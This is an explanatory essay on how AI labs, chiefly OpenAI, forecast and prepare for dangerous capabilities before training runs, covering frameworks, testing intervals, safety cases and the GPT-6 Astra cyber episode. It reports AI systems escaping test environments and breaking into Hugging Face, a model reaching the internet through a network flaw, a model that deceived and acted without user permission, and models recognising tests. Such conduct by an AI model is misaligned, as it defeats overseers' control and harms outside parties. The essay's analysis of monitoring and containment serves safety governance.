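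The laboratory trial with novices was similar to a limit eval but couldn't rule out a substantial benefit from AI, so even a test that closely resembles the real danger may be inconclusive.

### What the "measurable" criterion leaves out

OpenAI has good reason to want measurable risks, because without a test it couldn't set a useful threshold or know when to add safeguards and when it could safely do without them. But this criterion steers attention towards fields where good tests already exist, and capabilities that are hard to test can be just as dangerous. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked areas as those with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

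Suppose ten dangerous abilities each have a 10% chance of appearing in the next model, independently of one another, and a developer has tests for six of them. If all six tests are negative and perfectly reliable, the chance that the model has at least one of the other four is

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

Before testing, there was a 65% chance that the model had at least one of the ten abilities. The tests have lowered that chance a lot, but a report covering only the six tested abilities would make the model look much safer than it is.

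The developer narrows the list again when it chooses what to forecast. If the pilot models show a usable trend for only three of the six remaining abilities, the forecasts cover three of the original ten. Those three are probably abilities that smaller models already have to some degree, which makes them the least likely to surprise anyone.

OpenAI's wording reduces this bias somewhat. An area can qualify before a test for it exists, as long as OpenAI could construct one. The Research Categories can also include dangers that OpenAI can't yet measure. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI considers nuclear risks severe, but says it can't study them fully on its own because of classified information and physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. It therefore plans to work with US national security officials on how to assess the risk.

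The criterion also requires that a test closely track the potential for harm. Biology tests may not meet this standard, because models that scored highly on virology questions didn't clearly help novices in the laboratory. OpenAI tracks biology anyway, and its framework allows for laboratory studies as a check on the automated tests. This is sensible, given how many people a biological weapon could kill, but it suggests that deciding what counts as "measurable" takes judgement, and that a company could relax the standard for other areas too.

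### Persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 and dropped it in 2025, without making it a Research Category. It wrote that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion didn't fit the criteria. This explanation doesn't support the idea that OpenAI dropped persuasion because it was hard to measure. OpenAI didn't specify which criteria persuasion failed to meet.

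In 2023, OpenAI had already sketched many ways to measure persuasion, including tests of whether a model's writing changes political beliefs, whether the model can get employees to enter their passwords on a fake website, and whether its writing raises more money for charity than human writing does. OpenAI reserved the highest risk level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

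*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and Oxford, reported results on a test similar to the charity test. It found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. OpenAI's 2023 scale rated a model medium if it was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and high if it was as persuasive as a person who can change a whole country. A system that beats experts in single conversations seems to be above medium, but the experiments don't show that it has reached high.

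These results weaken any claim that persuasion can't be measured. They don't show that it meets OpenAI's other criteria, because persuading someone to donate more is far less severe than causing thousands of deaths. They may not even meet the stricter part of the measurable criterion, since nobody knows how well success at fundraising predicts the ability to swing an election or start a riot. Harm from persuasion may also build up slowly, through many small changes of opinion, in which case it would be hard to classify as instantaneous.

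Karnofsky's six tripwires include a dramatic increase in the number of people persuaded per dollar spent, a measure that makes cost as important as skill. Suppose an AI raises three times as much money per conversation as a canvasser, and each conversation costs a tenth as much (an invented figure). The AI would then raise 30 times as much per dollar spent.

OpenAI argues that other policies suit the problem better. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and sets rules for its models' behaviour in its Model Spec. It also says it continues to study how persuasive its models are, and argues that much of the solution has to come from society, for example through standards that show where content came from. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version of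 the Model Spec made human agency one of its five core values, and that current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

The Model Spec and the usage rules are reasonable ways to limit misuse of OpenAI's own products. But they address a model's tendencies and customers' conduct, and neither measures how persuasive the company's next model could be. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing test results for the tracked areas with each major release. That commitment no longer covers persuasion, so anyone who later wants to forecast it may have fewer scores to work from.

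### What the law requires

Persuasion has since returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company complies with Californian and EU rules on frontier AI. This category includes influence operations and election interference. The document also covers cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

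The legal document has a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework, which is part of why their lists differ. The legal document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the framework starts at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Manipulation returned to the list, but OpenAI doesn't treat it like the other three risks. For those, it estimates probability and severity before release and describes three levels of capability for each. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no capability levels for it. OpenAI thinks monitoring how people use a model after release often works better than testing the model beforehand, because an influence operation may be visible only as a pattern across many accounts. However, this monitoring can't provide a warning before the model is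 trained.

The EU rules come closer to requiring forecasts. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys and joint forecasts. They must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

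The Code requires signatories to consider timing, which OpenAI's five criteria leave out. But they have to estimate a date, so a company could comply by extending a trend over time, without predicting what a particular training run will produce. The estimated date could also move a great deal between updates, as AISI's changing estimates for hacking suggest. The Code also lets each company choose its method. OpenAI presents its governance framework as the public summary of a fuller document, so it may have estimates that outsiders can't see.

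### Whether any lab has a stated method

OpenAI's two Preparedness Frameworks both contain commitments that depend on forecasts, but neither contains a method for choosing which capabilities to forecast.

There is less evidence about other companies. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, outlined how the company would choose its thresholds. Staff would study the ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum capability it would need to play a part in that harm. This method helps decide which capabilities to track, but not which of them could be forecast from smaller models.

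Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 included a small forecasting step. After a full round of tests, staff would informally estimate how likely further training and better elicitation were to improve the results before the next round. This helps in deciding how large a safety margin to leave, but it starts from test results on an existing model.

Both companies have since revised these policies. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, is built around safety roadmaps and Risk Reports. The older passages therefore don't establish what either company does now, and the claim about the whole industry remains unproven.

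How labs forecast capabilities may soon matter more. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it. They would have to consider its alignment, how well they could monitor it, and their own security. Companies can't test a model that doesn't exist, so they would have to base the assessment on some expectation of what the model will be able to do.

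Companies have good reasons to forecast only a few capabilities, but they should still explain how they choose them. They need a threat model first, because a precise forecast is no use if nobody knows how the capability could cause harm. Forecasting also takes time away from testing and building safeguards, and OpenAI wanted a compact list partly so that it could work efficiently. Limited time makes it more important for a company to know which forecasts are likely to work.

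### What a stated method would contain

A lab could choose and forecast capabilities in four steps. It would list targets, test how predictable they were on past models, record a forecast before training, and score the forecast afterwards. OpenAI has tried versions of the last three steps separately, in its forecasts for GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, but it hasn't published anything that combines them for a dangerous capability.

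The list of targets should include every capability the company worries about, even those it can't measure or predict. For each capability, the list should include the test, the score that would count as dangerous, and the elicitation methods testers will use.

A company can test which targets are predictable by fitting a curve to its older models' results, forecasting the results of its newer models and measuring the error. It should also check that the curve does better than a simple guess, such as that the next model will improve as much as the last one did. How small the error needs to be depends on how close the forecast is to the dangerous score, as in this invented example.

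| Target | Dangerous score | Typical error on past models | Forecast for the planned model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known software flaws | 80% | 5 points | 55% | Probably below the threshold |
| Taking over a whole network | 30% | 25 points | 20% | Can't tell |
| Planning laboratory work | 60% | 10 points | 85% | Probably above the threshold |
| Manipulating an election | No test | – | – | Can't forecast |

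The forecast for taking over a network is below the danger threshold, so a company that published only the forecasts would make this target look safe. But given the typical error, the real score could easily be above the threshold. The company should also publish the last row, which shows where a forecast can't support any decision about safety.

A forecasting method that worked on past models may fail on new ones, as AISI found when two new models far exceeded the trend it had found in hacking ability. A company can test its forecasts on only a few generations of its own models, and the next one may use a new training method. It should therefore make its forecast ranges wider than past errors alone would suggest, and say how much wider.

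Companies need to put the forecast on record before training starts, along with the planned compute, the version of the test and the range of likely scores. If they don't want competitors to see these details, they could give the document to an auditor or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the text. The code doesn't reveal the forecast, but it will no longer match if anyone edits the document later.

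After training, the company would run the tests it had named and publish the result next to the forecast. A single result is weak evidence of overconfidence, but a series can show whether the company is overconfident. Suppose it has given ranges that should contain the true score 80% of the time. Out of 12 ranges, about ten should contain the true score. If only six do, the ranges are very likely too narrow, because well-calibrated ranges would contain six or fewer of the 12 scores only about 2% of the time.

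The company could also state the probability that the model will cross each threshold and grade these forecasts with the Brier score, which here is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the model crosses the threshold, 0 if it doesn't). If the company gives a probability of 10% and the model stays below the threshold, the score is 0.01. If the model crosses it, the score is 0.81. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a company with a higher average would have done better by giving that answer every time. Because the average treats false alarms and missed dangers alike, the company should also count how often a model crossed a threshold after the company had called this unlikely.

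## Planning for safety before a training run

Even a developer that scores its forecasts carefully won't be able to forecast some capabilities, but it still has to decide how to train its next model. It has five main options, which it can combine.

| Option | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and prepare | The warning comes early enough to build the safeguards | Work on safeguards that may prove unnecessary |
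| Test at fixed steps of compute | The ability takes more than one step to develop | Repeated testing, and idle chips if the run waits for results |
| Set test thresholds below the feared level | The ability can't cross the margin between two tests | False alarms |
| Apply strong security from the start | The security holds, whatever the model can do | Slower research and extra computation |
| Require a safety case before the run continues | Reviewers can recognise a weak argument | Delay whenever the evidence is inconclusive |

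An imprecise forecast can still help with slow preparations. If a developer expects a dangerous ability to arrive in 4 to 14 months and needs nine months to improve its security, it should start now, because it has to plan for the early end of the range. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, staff use scaling laws to estimate how much training compute would take their models past certain test scores, and regularly tell the chief executive when this might happen. The company also publishes a timetable for improving its security as its models improve.

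If the pilot models show no trend at all, the developer has to rely on the other options.

### Tests during the run

METR's template requires a full round of dangerous-capability tests for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. It also requires a round every six months, to catch gains from post-training.

Suppose a developer plans a run with 64 times the compute of its last tested model, using the same methods. If it tests at every fourfold increase in compute, it has three test points, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

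| Test | Compute, relative to the last tested model | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 6% |
| 2 | 16 times | 25% |
| 3 | 64 times | 100% |

The third test comes when the model is finished, so an ability that is absent at 25% of the run could be fully developed before the developer finds it. By then, the developer would also have used the other three-quarters of the compute. Testing at every doubling of compute gives six test points, but half the compute still falls between the last two. The developer could add tests at 50% and 75% of the run, which would make the last step an increase in compute of only a third.

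Testing also takes time. If the run lasts 100 days and a round of tests takes three weeks, the results for the copy saved 25% of the way through arrive on day 46. By then, the model has had almost twice as much training as that copy. Pausing the run during testing would solve this, but the chips would sit idle unless the developer had other work for them.

A copy saved partway through training may also seem weaker than it is, partly because it hasn't been through post-training. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to fine-tune models for dangerous capabilities before testing them, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fine-tuning gives a better idea of what someone could get the copy to do, but makes each round of testing more expensive.

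Whether fourfold steps are small enough depends on how quickly abilities develop. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that they may be too large, citing research by Olsson and colleagues for the claim that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the text in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. That figure is second-hand, so it isn't enough to decide how often to test. But Baherwani and colleagues' experiments support the broader point that such abilities can appear quickly, since the sudden jump they found was in a simple kind of in-context learning.

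Even if the fivefold figure is right, at least one test would fall within the change, because a fivefold increase is wider than the fourfold step between tests. That test might still come too early for the ability to be obvious. The assessment also suggests that a model's risk could change over a threefold increase or less. If such a change were equally likely to start anywhere on a logarithmic scale of compute, a threefold one would fall entirely between two fourfold tests about 21% of the time. Tests at every doubling would always catch part of a threefold change.

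### A margin below the danger

A developer can also respond before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous if half its attempts at an attack succeed, and it tests at every fourfold increase in compute. The warning threshold should be low enough that a model below it at one test can't reach 50% by the next. How low depends on how much the odds of success (successes divided by failures) can grow between tests.

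| Most the odds can grow in one step | Warning threshold | Straight failures needed to rule out that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | About 30 |
| 99 times | 1% | About 300 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

The developer therefore still needs to forecast the fastest plausible growth, though not the model's actual score. Even this is hard to judge. A developer that had only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network test, would have needed a very low threshold, and probably very many attempts, to get any warning that GPT-6 Astra would solve it.

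Weak elicitation is another reason to leave a wide margin. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no company's testers can elicit every capability that people on the internet eventually will, so the thresholds have to allow for what others might find.

The drawback of a low threshold is false alarms. METR's template limits the disruption they cause by using cheap tests to trigger more thorough ones, rather than to stop development immediately. One cheap test asks multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. Human experts scored 79% on it, and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. A company using the template would set its threshold well below both scores. Frontier models passed that threshold long ago, so their developers need harder tests.

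Anthropic's early policy called for new tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with test thresholds set below the capability level considered dangerous to leave a safety buffer. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling and relied more on forecasts. A buffer can give warning of an increase in capability that nobody predicted, as long as the increase isn't too large. An accurate forecast can give much more notice than a buffer, but developers may get no warning if the forecast is wrong.

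Anthropic has since moved to safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, and in 2025 OpenAI dropped its tests at every doubling. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI instead planned automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, to keep up with frequent updates that don't retrain a model from scratch. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment didn't increase the overall risk.

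### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its 2025 framework to GPT-6 Astra. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI says a Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

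On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection against theft of its parameters, and began monitoring all its work as an agent. It also paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules.

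OpenAI had already slowed down for another reason. In July, agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved its security.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, says that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and to check its safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level.

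By then OpenAI had much more specific evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

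The August tests gave OpenAI more than three weeks to prepare before it confirmed the danger. They also gave it a warning about Astra's successors, since the large run it held back was for future versions of the model. The tests came too late to give a warning before Astra itself was trained. When OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, Astra could probably already do much of what OpenAI confirmed in September.

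None of these announcements cites a forecast made before Astra's training. The closest earlier warning found in a limited search came in December 2025, when OpenAI said its new models were likely to pose a high cybersecurity risk (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, so the warning was useful. However, High is the level below Critical, and the warning was about new models in general, not the result of one training run. OpenAI may have made more specific forecasts privately.

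Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission. Even a perfect forecast of hacking ability wouldn't have revealed these tendencies. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, so failing a test after training doesn't necessarily waste the money spent on pretraining.

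### Security that doesn't wait for a test result

Under METR's template, a company must be able to stop most cybercrime groups from stealing a model that could help with chemical or biological weapons before it develops that model. Before developing one that could automate AI research, it must be able to stop nation states that make the theft a top priority. Since the company needs this protection before the model exists, it can't wait to test the model. It has to either forecast the model's dangerous capabilities correctly or protect every large training run as if the model will have them.

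Protecting every run takes money, time and computation. OpenAI says that securing its research environments after the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, a significant number of its workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Its monitoring begins with detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used to run the models it covers.

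Even strong isolation can fail if the model is good enough at finding gaps. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in the network settings. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A plan to stop a dangerous run needs a similar system, because a capable agent can do a lot of damage while staff shut down its tasks one by one.

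OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The company also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated system. This is a sensible test, but it only covers models OpenAI already has, and the model in training may turn out to be better at escaping than any of them.

### Safety cases for a training run

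A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how to apply them to deploying frontier AI. A safety case can also cover the decision to train a model, since *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts training as part of the development a developer may have to justify.

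Under METR's template, a company must write a safety case before it trains a leading model further. The case must show that the next increase in scale won't produce a dangerous ability for which the company lacks safeguards. It draws on test results, scaling laws and records of what the model did during tests. An outside organisation reviews the case, and the company may train the model only as far as the approved case allows.

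The main advantage of requiring an approved safety case before training is that weak evidence counts against going ahead. Suppose a developer wants to use 16 times the compute of its last model, and that model and all the smaller ones failed every attempt at a hacking exercise. To get a safety case approved, the developer would have to explain why the larger model will fail too, and the earlier failures alone don't establish that. Without this requirement, it might treat those failures as a reason to go ahead. It could respond by adding safeguards, or by asking to increase the compute fourfold and then test again.

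On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a different approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page describes as initial guidelines. METR's safety case argues that a model will lack a dangerous ability, or that the company will have safeguards against it. OpenAI's guidelines mostly concern how to keep a model under control during reinforcement learning, whatever it can do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives several of OpenAI's recommendations:

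- penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress
- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter
- monitor training live, with a system that can pause a run automatically

A developer can follow these guidelines without knowing which dangerous ability will appear. But it still has to assume that its containment can hold the model, which was not true of the model that reached the internet nine days earlier. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability. Mowshowitz isn't sure the proposal is enough, but thinks OpenAI would improve greatly by carrying it out in full.

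The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, although Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining. One reason to start with reinforcement learning is that a model usually begins using tools and taking actions at that stage, so that is when it could first break out. But a developer could follow all the guidelines without making a safety case for the pretraining run that created a new ability.

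In November, OpenAI described a process with three stages: research, internal use, and release. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's alignment as it gains access to other systems. The reviews depend on what the model will be allowed to do next rather than on how much compute it has used. An ability that appears early in a long research stage could therefore exist for some time before the next review, and OpenAI would have to catch it through monitoring and other tests. The reviews are also internal. OpenAI's safety advisory group may examine the decisions and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, whereas METR's template gives an outside organisation the power to refuse.

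### Telling governments before training

A developer can also give other people time to prepare. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before and during training where appropriate. They also agreed to share details that they couldn't publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests what this could include:

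- the expected start and end dates of the run
- the expected training compute
- a description of the training data, such as how much of it consists of biological sequences
- the model's expected capabilities, and whether they will approach a threshold
- plans for monitoring and testing the model
- the location and security of the data centre

Belfield argues that with this notice, testers could have staff ready when training ends and governments could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. An institute that first heard of a model on its release would have no time to build a test like Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months preparing.

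He also thinks governments could check the expected capabilities against the planned compute, data and length of the run, because scaling laws connect them. This would work better for general ability than for a particular danger. A company's figures could be consistent and still be little help in predicting whether the model will be able to break into a network.

Much of the list would be useful even if the company had no idea what the model would be able to do. The company should know the dates, the compute and the data before training starts. If the data includes biological sequences, that is a reason to prepare biology tests. The company should be free to say that it doesn't know what capabilities to expect. If it had to name a level, officials might treat a guess as an assurance.

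Belfield considers the burden on companies small compared with the cost of a frontier run, since they should already have the information. They probably do have the dates and compute figures, but they have published little evidence that they predict dangerous capabilities systematically. Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because competitors could learn about a company's costs and release dates. Companies could publish a summary and give governments the details. For example, a company might say publicly that its security meets its commitments, and tell the government in confidence which attackers it could withstand.

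### The cost of general caution

All these precautions can delay useful models, sometimes because of a danger that never appears. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers whose work didn't meet the new security requirements would have to wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's September pause had "a real competitive cost".

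Restrictions can also make people less safe. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged limiting Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from using it to fix their own security flaws. Nick Mo, who runs the security company Ridge Security Technology, told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*) that attackers already use open models with similar abilities, so limiting legitimate customers makes matters worse. This is a stronger argument against restricting a finished model than against isolating one during training, which only delays defenders' access.

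A precaution that protects against several dangers can be worthwhile even if none of them would justify it alone. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm if the model had a particular dangerous ability. The delay is worth its cost if the chance that the model has the ability is above 2%. If ten unrelated abilities each have a 1% chance of appearing and would each cause that much harm, none of them justifies the delay alone. But the chance that at least one appears is nearly 10%, so a delay that protects against all ten is easily worth its cost. Better security often protects against many dangers, whereas a filter for questions about viruses protects against only one kind.

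The same calculation could justify waiting forever, because some unlikely danger always remains. A developer therefore needs to decide in advance what would let the run continue. OpenAI resumed its largest run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, although it hadn't finished assessing Astra. A developer that sets such conditions before booking its chips can include the likely delay in its schedule.

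Competition makes waiting harder, because the company that pauses bears the disadvantages while others share the benefit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and says it made the decision independently of any security incidents. OpenAI wants shared standards that require companies to show they have adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, possibly based on common limits on loss. But John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, doubts that companies can police themselves. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the companies now promising to slow down had warned about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier and hadn't put them in place.
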